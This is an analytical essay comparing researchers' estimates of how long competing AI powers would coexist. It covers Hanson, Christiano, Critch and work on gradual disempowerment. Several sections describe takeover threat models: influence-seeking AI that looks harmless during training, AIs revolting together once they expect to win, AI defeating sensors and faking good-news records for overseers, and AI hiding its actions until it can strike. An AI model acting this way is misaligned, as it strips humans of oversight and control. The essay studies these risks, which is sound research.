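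A year or two would give rival ems very little time to conquer the world but a very long time to scheme about it, because much of what they could do to one another would still depend on calendar time. Hanson noted that physical transport would seem very slow to typical ems. If a convoy needed ten hours to reach a rival city, the defenders would experience more than a year in which to argue and prepare. Negotiations and plots could fill centuries of em history within one calendar year, while construction and the movement of goods continued at the speed of machinery.

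### An unknown successor

Hanson told an interviewer in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that after the em era "something else may happen, I know not what". In the book, he suggests that the next era's economy would double in hours. Ten doublings at that pace would take a few days, though he also stressed that physical limits must eventually stop such growth.

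The em era's successor might have one ruler or many. The era could end with Bostrom's second transition, in which a single group builds a decisive new AI, but Hanson thought that unlikely. He expected AI not based on ems to reach human level only after the em economy had doubled many times, and he thought it quite unlikely that such AI would grow explosively in one small place and suddenly take over the world.

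His account of em politics includes pressures both toward and away from concentrated power. Strong central rulers become more practical because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and fill positions of trust with short-lived copies. A ruler could also reassure a wary citizen without revealing secrets. Copies of both would enter a sealed computer, the ruler's copy would explain everything, and only a yes or no from the citizen's copy would come out. Firms would be larger than today's and hold bigger market shares, and cities and firms would be more unequal.

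Hanson expected shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with heavy lobbying and sudden, disruptive changes of policy. No coalition in his account wins permanently. He treated stronger global government as a variation on his main scenario, and he thought the surveillance needed to enforce worldwide limits on copying ems would be hard to manage.

Hanson was similarly undecided about war. Ems might fight more because they are poor, or less because the typical em has decades or centuries of experience and so prefers peace. Big cities would probably fight fewer small wars and more big ones. An em with backup copies has little reason to fear death, but it would still fear the destruction of the hardware and cities it depends on. Hanson gave no odds that one city-state would conquer the others.

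Hanson expected power to spread out over millions of years, unless a government managed to span the universe. Signals between galaxies take so long that cultures would drift apart, and defense would take far fewer resources than attack because journeys are so long. This suggests rivalry might return even after a period of unity on Earth, but it isn't evidence about whether the em era would end in unity.

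When comparing estimates, Hanson's figure of a year or two is best read as a minimum, because in his scenario rivals coexist for that whole period and may continue to do so afterward.

### How long other AI would take

The em era would also end early if somebody built human-level AI without copying a brain. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to readers who thought such AI would appear within hours of the first ems.

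Hanson estimated that at past rates of progress, a typical subfield of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. Three centuries is twenty doublings of an economy that doubles every 15 years. If ems arrived when AI was halfway there, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months if the economy doubled monthly.

Hanson then adjusted this for features of an em economy. Researchers could inspect and experiment on emulated brains, and if that doubled the speed of AI research relative to everything else, only five doublings would remain. But an em economy would get much of its growth from making more ems rather than from new ideas. If half its growth came that way, the same progress in AI would take twenty doublings. The upper half of the resulting range of five to twenty months agrees with the year or two from the historical pattern. The agreement is partly luck, because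 the number of doublings depends on the guess that ems arrive at the halfway point.

Hanson argued that research has diminishing returns, in reply to readers who had imagined a million first-rate em researchers working on AI at a million times human speed. That would be a hundred billion times today's effort, enough to do three centuries of research in a tenth of a second. But most useful innovation comes from people making and using things, and where economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress has grown more like the square root of their number. A hundred times as many researchers would then make progress only ten times as fast.

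Diminishing returns alone would not keep the em era from ending quickly, though. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that speedup three centuries of research would take a little over eight hours. Hanson's argument about cost matters more. A million ems at a million times human speed cost as much to run as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also argued that fast researchers would speed up most other fields too, leaving AI's progress per economic doubling about the same.

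In Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), McCluskey gave "maybe a 15% chance" that Hanson was basically right about when non-em AI would arrive, given Hanson's assumptions about ems. He thought that more intelligent ems could by themselves more than double the speed of AI research, and that they might have other advantages, such as cheaper training data. He also questioned using a typical subfield as a yardstick. If "subfield" means a method of building AI, one successful method can make the rest obsolete, as neural networks had largely done to genetic algorithms.

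The 15% applies only to the timing of non-em AI, and McCluskey didn't estimate how long the em era would last. He added that the book would still be valuable if ems dominated the world for just one subjective decade. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that decade in less than four calendar days.

### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, doubted Hanson's predictions of both growth and peace. In a list of criticisms on Econlib in June 2016, he wrote that the global economy would never double in a year, let alone in a month, because of political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in the comments which bottleneck had a capacity that no amount of technology could double in a year. Another reader noted that an em needs only hardware, electricity and space connected to a network.

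If Caplan is right about growth, Hanson's formula gives a longer era. An economy that doubled every five years would need 50 years for ten doublings.

Caplan's other objection was that many em generations would pass in a short calendar time. Even a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each generation would add up, and he expected the risk to grow as ems developed an identity of their own. If the risk per generation is *p* and there are *n* generations, the chance of at least one conflict is:

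1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In a reply to Hanson on Econlib, Caplan calculated that a risk of 0.5% per em generation comes to about 40% per calendar year. This assumes roughly a hundred generations a year, which at 1,000 times human speed gives each generation about ten years of experience. If each generation had 25 years of experience, there would be 40 generations a year and the annual risk would be 18%.

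Hanson answered that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two. That is a reasonable reply to worries about the next human generation, but Caplan's 40% is for the first year. Hanson's own figure was not much lower. According to Caplan's account of their debate in October 2016, also on Econlib, Hanson put the chance that ems exterminate mankind within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

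Hanson's case for peace was that wars usually break out between separate nations and ethnic groups, and rarely between people who trade, mix and share institutions. Ems who depended on the same laws to protect their own property might leave human property alone, much as workers today seldom rob retirees. Caplan's point about separate identities challenges this argument, since ems would have centuries of their own history within a few months.

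The same arithmetic applies to the rivalry between em clans and cities. If one city-state had a 1% chance of conquering the rest in each subjective decade, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a calendar year. This assumes the danger grows with the time ems experience. To the extent that conquest depends on building and moving weapons, the danger grows with calendar time instead, and the rivalry could easily outlast the era.

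### AI without ems

Hanson wrote that even if ems took many centuries to develop, they would still arrive before ordinary human-level AI. AI has instead advanced a very long way through language models, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His estimate that a typical subfield of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates now looks far too long. The em era he described may never happen, because it depended most on ordinary AI being less than halfway to human level when ems arrived.

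Hanson does not seem to have published a new duration to replace the year or two. In *AI #170*, an issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, he describes language models as assistants that he now keeps beside him all the time, but this is a remark about his work habits, not a forecast.

Some of Hanson's reasoning applies to AI of any kind. The growth-mode calculation does not depend on brain emulation, and his argument about factories applies to any machines that can replace nearly all human workers. In the 2008 article, he said that machines that did most important mental tasks as well as humans would bring rapid growth, however quickly their intelligence improved afterwards. So someone who accepts the historical pattern could still expect the first economy run by machine labor to last about ten fast doublings.

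Hanson's second way of counting doublings doesn't apply to a world of rival AIs, because the AI that was supposed to end the em era would be starting this one. The politics are also less certain because today's AI systems don't have human minds. Ems do, which let Hanson predict how they would form clans, fear war and trust their own copies.

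## How much time do Christiano's gradual stories allow?

Paul Christiano expects ordinary machine learning, rather than the copied brains Hanson imagined, to spread through businesses, governments and armies. In 2021 he guessed that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling what people can get done to making human labor obsolete. He gave no figure for how long rival powers would compete after that, but he has since said he expects them to be around for a long time.

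### How control slips away

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the familiar picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. His two-part story assumes that people fail to solve intent alignment, his term for getting AI systems to try to do what their users want.

The first part begins with the fact that machine learning is best at goals people can easily measure. A campaign can train a system to win votes by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping voters decide whether a candidate would bring about the society they want. So AI raises profits and lowers reported crime faster than it improves what those figures are supposed to track. Companies end up profiting by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.

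For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the economy gets more complicated, they need AI for that work too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Many people get richer in the meantime, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Competition between states makes the process harder to stop. Christiano thought some states might slow down sharply but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

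In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for their own purposes. Training tests a huge number of ways to behave and keeps those that score well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because pleasing its trainers gets it more. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. They would start out useful and apparently harmless. Occasionally one would fail openly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. If people dealt well with the small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that scared them into doing more.

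In Christiano's story, society eventually depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. He called this a correlated automation failure and expected it to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave, the disruption puts others in situations their training never covered, and the failures spread. It could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it.

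At that point humans have lost control, but many powerful influence-seeking systems remain. Christiano did not describe them as sharing a goal or obeying a leader, so the world may be as multipolar as before, with no humans among the powers. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, suggested that AIs might merge. Christiano treated this as an added danger that did not change his outline.

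Another commenter, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, doubted that the systems would revolt together. He thought the most influential ones would police one another because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He compared a joint revolt to every world leader launching a coup at once. Dai answered that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power. The commanders fought one another for about twelve years, until the Nationalists nominally reunified the country in 1928.

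In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explained how AIs could revolt together without a detailed plan. As long as a takeover would fail, each AI has a reason to behave, because the others would stop it. Once the AIs could win by acting together, each has a reason to join if it expects the rest to join. A shock such as a war can change those expectations, and each AI that defects makes humans look more likely to lose. The AIs only need to expect the same thing at the same moment, and they could easily turn on each other afterwards.

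Carl Shulman described a mixed outcome in the comments on the 2019 post. AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army stayed under human control. Both kinds of state might then last, though he did not say for how long. He thought it more likely that humans would either fix the problem or lose nearly everything.

The only duration in the post is "several years", which refers to the time people might have to prepare. Christiano wrote that he would be scared even if AI progress left them that long. In the comments, he guessed that a robot takeover might come on the order of a year after things go off the rails. He also wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought the decline in the first part of the post could look brief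 from the outside, although it reads as if it takes decades.

### One to five years

Christiano gave his main estimate in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He estimated the time from when AI has effectively doubled human productivity to when it has made humans effectively obsolete as workers. He used three years as an example and gave one to five years as his best guess. He guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the same change taking only one month.

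Christiano reasoned from the cost of getting a given result from an AI system, which tends to halve in roughly a year. This has little effect on the economy while AI does only a small share of the work. Cheaper software for self-driving cars, for example, doesn't produce many more cars or roads. Once AI can replace workers and researchers, halving its cost is more like doubling the workforce.

Christiano illustrated this with a deliberately simple model in which people and AI are interchangeable. Human output grows by a couple of percent a year and AI output by about 100%. The table uses 2% for human growth and starts when the two outputs are equal, so total output is twice what people would produce alone.

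| Years after AI output equals human output | AI output as a multiple of human output | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 21% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 29 | 3% |

After one year people still do a third of the work, and after five they do almost none. Much of Christiano's range could therefore come from how "obsolete" is defined. He also acknowledged that real economies have bottlenecks and that people and AI may be more productive together than apart, which would slow the change. AI that improves AI would speed it up. He called himself "more hobbyist than expert" on economic growth.

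Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what happens before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano was responding to a story in which a laboratory's AI first gets good at improving AI, goes through many generations inside the laboratory before it has much effect elsewhere, and then takes over the world very quickly.

Christiano argued that if human researchers double AI's productivity every year, an AI that matches them only doubles the research effort, so the next doubling takes about six months. Bostrom's worked example starts in much the same way, but capability grows a thousandfold within a year and a half. Christiano's objection therefore makes a takeover within weeks unlikely. It doesn't rule out one within a year or so unless progress also gets harder, though Christiano did expect progress to slow.

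He also thought the leading project would be impossible to overlook. He imagined a $500 billion effort at Google that was automating the company and its neighbors, and that its government treated as a strategic asset. Others would have only moderately worse AI, although the cost of training might leave just a few very large firms. Rivals would steal the technology but usually remain a fair distance behind. He said a single idea worth a tenfold increase in computing power would be exceptional, and that such ideas get harder to find as a field matures. At one doubling a year, a tenfold gain is worth more than three years of progress, so the argument for several comparable rivals depends on these ideas staying rare or spreading quickly.

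Yudkowsky argued in his 2021 debate with Christiano that a small improvement can abruptly change what an AI is able to do. An AI that can hide only 95% of its actions has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them and strike. He also expected regulation to keep weaker systems from transforming the economy first. If he is right, the first AI past the threshold could defeat everyone, which would end the rivalry and human influence at about the same time.

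In Christiano's account, those two events need not happen at the same time. His estimate of one to five years is for how long human work stays important during the change, not for the time until a singleton. He told Filan that by default AI systems would run most of the militaries that mattered. He also imagined a civilization run by AI that goes through centuries of change in a couple of years and then has a nuclear war, which would require at least two sides. Humans also might not lose control when the window ends, because they could still own companies and govern states that no longer need their labor. In 2019 he thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

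### The dates since 2021

Christiano was much less sure when the window would open. In 2021 he gave a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would be doing most things much faster than people and taking over most jobs. He put the chance at about 25% within twenty years and 50% within forty, or by 2061.

AI has advanced much faster than those even odds by 2061 would suggest, and Christiano moved his dates earlier. Dwarkesh Patel summarized Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 in a 2023 interview for his podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Others expect AI sooner. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast and reported that his median was 2029, with a 10% to 20% chance that progress would reach a long plateau. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a plan to deliberately slow AI down, under which only 8% of Americans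 would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Even so, the window has not opened by Christiano's economic standard. He expected the economy to be growing several times faster than usual when the window opened, and it isn't. An earlier start wouldn't by itself shorten the window, because he based its length on how fast AI gets cheaper. If the cost of AI now falls by more than half each year, the window would be shorter by the same reasoning.

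### What Christiano means by slow

Christiano is the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, but his definition allows for extremely fast change. In *Takeoff Speeds*, a February 2018 blog post, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate.

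Kokotajlo tested the definition on the past, looking for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Kokotajlo decided that the centuries around 1300 did not qualify. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled over an earlier 1,200-year period.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that a takeoff can fail Christiano's test even when AI improves steadily, because AI may have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming everything. Christiano replied by working out where the boundary lies if AI and human output are simply added together.

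Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100, so the total nearly doubled, and a little human growth would complete the doubling and make the takeoff slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 150 to 300. The total grew by only about half in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

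The label "gradual" matters less for the length of the window than it seems to. If AI output triples each year, it goes from matching human output to 7.5 times as much in a little under two years. If it quadruples each year, that takes about a year and a half. Both are within Christiano's range of one to five years.

Christiano's confidence in a slow takeoff has fallen. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In his comment on the later post, he raised this to 40% or 50% because he thought the output of advanced AI was already more than tripling each year. Most of the added probability was for worlds near the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave very abrupt scenarios less than a 10% chance.

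He had reasons to expect slower change than his model implies. Building computers takes time, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the amount of research. But AI companies might put most of their systems to work on AI itself. Progress could then speed up when AI was equivalent to only millions of people, long before it matched the billions in the world economy.

### A story centered on three years

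Christiano came closer to giving dates in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to get from a "kind-of-weird world" to the singularity, the point where technological change becomes overwhelmingly fast, depending largely on what one counts as weird. He centered the story on three years, which felt a bit fast to him.

The story begins with AI running factories and designing new ones. American defense officials want the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China, because a country even a few years behind could become irrelevant. Soon people can't judge a factory design or a war plan for themselves, so they judge AI by results. When an AI investment adviser puts clients into a fraud, its makers retrain it to avoid anything that people would later recognize as fraud. Cities install automated defenses against criminal drones.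 States sign treaties that no human understands, but the treaties seem to work, since nobody is dying.

Either country could still shut its machines down, but doing so alone would make it militarily irrelevant. Eventually the AI systems defeat the sensors that people rely on to detect trouble. They replace the records with images of good news and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The rivalry between states lasts through most of the story, and people are still worrying about an invisible and very sophisticated enemy shortly before the end. The story ends without covering whether the American and Chinese systems would then fight, merge or ignore one another. If the story takes three years, the multipolar world lasts at least roughly three years. Christiano called the story somewhat unlikely. In it, alignment is harder and society more competent than he expected, and he thought a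 real society might fall into disorder much earlier.

### Why rivals might keep their shares

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) suggests why rivals could survive even very fast growth. He supposed that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans can do something equivalent and gain about as much. He meant flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which its owner can later use for any purpose.

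Suppose an unaligned AI controls 10% of the world's resources and doubles them every year by building automated factories. If everyone else can build equally good factories with AI that works for them, their resources double too, and the unaligned AI still has 10% even if the economy grows a thousandfold. The same reasoning suggests that one state or firm can't win simply by growing.

The assumption gives less protection against other kinds of consolidation. A country can copy a rival's weapons and still lose a war decided by the first strike, and rivals could still agree to unite. The assumption also preserves the powers' starting shares, so a bloc that already had most of the world's resources would keep them.

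Dai objected that people would make mistakes that a well-run AI would not. An AI that deferred to its owner's immediate wishes might be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for the owner to understand, and an unaligned rival could take advantage. He also thought the assumption was a goal for researchers. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments. The AI he had in mind would use everything its rivals knew to choose which resources to gather, even if its owner could not follow the reasoning. But he accepted that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed a good idea at the time, and that this would increase its share.

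In his 2023 conversation with Patel, Christiano described a typical future in which groups of humans keep competing economically and militarily, with AI systems increasingly running the companies and fighting the wars on their behalf. He thought there was "a long time left" of having many states and economic powers. But in the very long run he expected something like a strong world government, because wars are costly and people would eventually find a way to organize the world without them.

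This is the closest Christiano comes to estimating how long the rivalry itself would last, and he didn't say how many years he meant by a long time. He said he never thinks as far as a hundred calendar years ahead. He also expected AI to bring the peaceful world sooner by doing much of the necessary thinking quickly. Patel had quoted Shulman's suggestion that an intelligence explosion might fit a thousand years of intellectual or social progress into about a month, and Christiano said his own view was perhaps less extreme. At Shulman's pace, states could go through a thousand years of rivalry and diplomacy and form a world government within weeks.

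## Do Critch's stories ever end in a single power?

Christiano's stories stop soon after humans lose control, with several AI systems still active. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has written similar stories that continue until the last human dies. In his best-known ones, no single power wins, and companies or automated organizations are still trading and competing when people die out. His 2025 story, in which two AIs govern together, comes closest to ending with a single ruler.

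In 2024 Critch also published a forecast with dates, which implies that the last people would die 10 to 20 years after AGI arrives. He hasn't estimated how long the rivalry between AIs would continue after that.

### A process that needs no winner

Critch told the best-known stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is something a group keeps doing regardless of which member does which part. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. It is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the way, and people can swap places without changing where the group ends up. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to stop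 that friend alone.

Critch thought economic competition could work the same way. Companies that automate get work done faster and take business from those that don't, so the economy moves toward automation no matter which company goes first or which jobs it automates. Making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, would change little because a competitor would take its place.

Bostrom worried about a project that gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. In Critch's account, the trouble comes from companies trying to keep up with one another, so it can happen without anyone getting far ahead. Critch accepted that a singleton could also cover the Earth with factories, but he thought competing powers were more likely to do it, because competition favors whoever produces fastest.

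### The slow story and the fast one

The slow story begins when researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Software companies turn it into an assistant for managers, and the managers find it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing, trade more and more with one another, until they can operate without buying anything from outside the group. Critch called this network the production web.

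Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies. The workers get generous retirement packages and everyone gets very cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers can't find any. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

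Critch told this story in three versions to show how little the details matter, and humans die out in all three. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate fast enough to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so strict countries relax their rules or decline. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find they would have to fight a civil war to do it.

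The fast story starts with a fictional company that wants people to use its new digital currency. It releases free software for building automated organizations, which arrange business deals by email and take a cut. Some of them run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies to make those companies more willing to deal. One organization wins people over by building free houses, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and gives free cars and yachts to homeowners who might complain about falling house prices. Another persuades every nuclear power to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of their leaders.

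| Stage | Slow story | Fast story |
|---|---|---|
| The key software appears | "Someday" | Day 1 |
| Automated organizations have deals with almost every major company | No date | Day 150 |
| Machines take over the physical work | Within a few years | From about month 6 |
| Rivals divide up territory | Doesn't happen | Early in year two |
| Humans realize they can't stop it | No date | Some months later |
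| Humans die out | No date | No date |

Neither story dates the extinction or describes an end to the rivalry, and neither of the times given is the length of a multipolar period. "Within a few years" is how long companies take to stop needing workers, and "year two" is when the automated organizations become strong enough to divide the world.

### Three sectors

Early in year two of the fast story, three of the automated organizations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until it runs out of materials. One organization expands faster than the other two. To avoid conflict, the three agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a later war.

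Bostrom's reasoning would suggest that the leader should win instead. If every factory adds five more each day, the total grows sixfold daily, so an organization two days ahead has 36 times as many factories as its rival. The only reason Critch gives for the leader to settle is that it wants to avoid a fight.

One possible reason is that growth this fast can't last. A single factory would become 60 million in ten days, so the organizations would run short of land within weeks. The leader would have little time to conquer its rivals, who would be fortifying in the meantime. But if attack is easier than defense, even a few days might be enough.

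The agreement doesn't create a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The story has no inspectors or enforcer, and any of the three could break the agreement and defend itself. They may stay at peace for a million years or go to war soon after the last human dies. The story therefore gives only a minimum duration, and that minimum is vague because the story doesn't date the extinction.

The 2021 post also describes a flash war. Two countries build systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if it attacks. One system malfunctions and sets off a war, whether the machines retaliate automatically or human officers act on the false alarm. The war kills everyone, so the rivalry ends without a single power taking over.

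### The forecast with dates

In 2024 Critch gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving the following year and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. He thought humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI and divided the other 85% between two routes to extinction.

| Outcome | Probability | Critch's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out | About 35% | 28 points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
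| Humans survive that stage, gradually cede control to AGI and die out | A further 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
| Humans survive | About 15% | |

The second row counts only worlds that avoid the first, so the 50% figure understates Critch's pessimism about the gradual route. On these estimates, people survive the arrival of AGI in 65% of futures but die out later in 50% of all futures, or about three-quarters of that 65%.

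Critch called the gradual route industrial dehumanization. Mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and other industries that machines need would keep growing without human workers. Healthcare, farming, education and others that serve only people would shrink. People would eventually die from pollution, shortages, armed conflict or all of these. He started a healthcare company partly to strengthen an industry whose work requires caring about humans.

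To get the implied duration, take 2030 as the latest likely date for AGI and subtract it from the dates of the last deaths:

2040 − 2030 = 10 years

2050 − 2030 = 20 years

The span is longer if AGI arrives earlier. If it had arrived in 2025, the range would be 15 to 25 years. If Brockman and Huang were right to say in September 2026 that AGI was here, the range is about 13 to 23 years.

Critch's 10 to 20 years is the time from AGI to the death of the last human, and it applies only to the gradual route. People would lose control well before that, sometime between 2030 and 2040, so measuring from AGI to the loss of control would give zero to ten years. Critch described the gradual route as multipolar but didn't say whether the rivals would stay separate throughout. If they did, the rivalry would last at least 10 to 20 years.

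In the discussion under his 2021 post, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, within the century, two or more cultures would each give up increasing control over their technology until humans died out. He gave a unipolar world takeover at most about 3%. By 2024 he was far gloomier. The 35% in the table is for an AI escaping control, but he didn't say that such an AI would go on to rule alone, so it isn't a new figure for a singleton.

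One reader of the 2024 forecast doubted that the gradual route would have time to happen. The reader argued that technology good enough to run an economy without people would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that if everyone was dead by 2035, early loss of control was the more likely cause. He expected the gradual route to take longer.

### Would aligned companies let their owners starve?

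Christiano made the best-known objection to the production web in the discussion under the 2021 post. He argued that if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the companies would still automate, trade and grow as fast as they could, but the owners would receive the proceeds and could spend them on staying alive. He asked Critch to name the decision at which an aligned chief executive would stop serving the shareholders. He argued that an aligned executive would warn the board where things were heading, and that if food or oxygen ran short, aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

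Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to put anyone out of business. He supposed that the average saver reinvests 99% of its income and someone with human needs reinvests only 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, the second saver's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%:

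Fraction of the original share remaining = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

Even at Christiano's rate, the economy would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^26 before the share fell to a hundredth of its starting value. The size of the loss depends on how much the economy grows, so faster growth only makes it happen sooner. Growing 10,000-fold takes a little over 13 doublings, which is about 13 years at one doubling a year and just over a year at Hanson's pace of one a month. Christiano added that taxes and wars move wealth much faster than differences in saving do.

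Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition would reduce it. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to check in less often. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes all the others would slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law doesn't help.

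He also pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision kept 99.99% of what the owners wanted, a long enough series would keep almost none of it. This assumes that errors compound and that nobody corrects them, and Christiano would dispute both assumptions.

Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. He and Critch were therefore partly arguing about what "misalignment" means. They also disagreed about whether people who could see disaster coming would manage to stop it.

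Carl Shulman thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown and still stay ahead of everyone else, since by his figures the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over 40% of the world's output. He thought honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die along with everybody else, giving them a much stronger motive to act than they have on climate change. He compared such a slowdown to the way nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another. He accepted that this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could block them.

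Critch's 2024 forecast includes a partial answer to both of them. He expected 1% to 10% of people to willingly accept the replacement of humans, because they care only about their own goals, dislike humanity or regard AI as its rightful heir. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thought as many as 10% of AI developers might feel this way. AI that faithfully obeyed such people would not protect everyone else. But Shulman's governments would still have strong reasons to stop them.

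During the exchange, Critch also suggested a way that many powers could become one. Wei Dai had suggested that groups whose members all want the same thing coordinate better than mixed groups. Critch applied this idea to the parts of each society that run production, which might cooperate so well with their counterparts abroad that they overwhelm the societies that created them. If they all valued production above all else, they might count as a singleton, since Bostrom's definition can include a world whose agents share the same basic values.

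Christiano asked why such companies would cooperate. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the companies that gave theirs away. It's a good objection, and Critch never gave an example that answered it. Without this kind of cooperation, the production web remains a set of separate companies, each pursuing its own gain.

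Christiano has since become more worried about AI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He seems less confident that people will align the AI in time, but this doesn't mean he now agrees with Critch, because his argument was always that aligned companies would keep serving their owners.

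### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of argument from companies to governments and culture. It argued that humans could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves gradually and no group of AIs plots to seize power.

They reason that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the army, every state could be in that position.

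Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind, and Kulveit and colleagues warned that the strongest economies could be those whose people had the least power.

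The paper gives no time scale of its own, but quotes Critch's dates and a 2002 remark by Bostrom that a decline of this kind might take "relatively long". In an online reply to critics, one of the paper's authors said that a case for faster change would be a good objection to the scenario, which needs a sustained period of unemployment caused by AI. If one power took over the world a few months after AGI, there would be no time for gradual erosion. The paper is weak evidence that rivalry would last, because it largely assumes a slow transition.

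A single world government would remove the pressure states put on one another. But companies would still compete under it, and culture could still drift, so people might lose their influence anyway.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might transform the economy, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would stop earning wages but would still own the companies, and that aligned AI could invest on their behalf. Governments could also tax the AIs' earnings. He expected wealth and power to become extremely concentrated, but in human hands. He guessed that all humans losing power even with alignment solved was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

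Davidson's alternative is closer to a single power than anything in the paper, but it may stop well short of one. He thought the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies were few enough to reach an agreement before they lost control, but they could reach one and still be rivals.

He also argued that the process might be too slow to finish. It requires AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but too poorly to look after people's interests. While the disempowerment played out over several years, millions of AI systems thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans could be working on alignment. Three years would give each over 300 years of thinking time. They would probably either solve alignment or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would make this an ordinary AI takeover.

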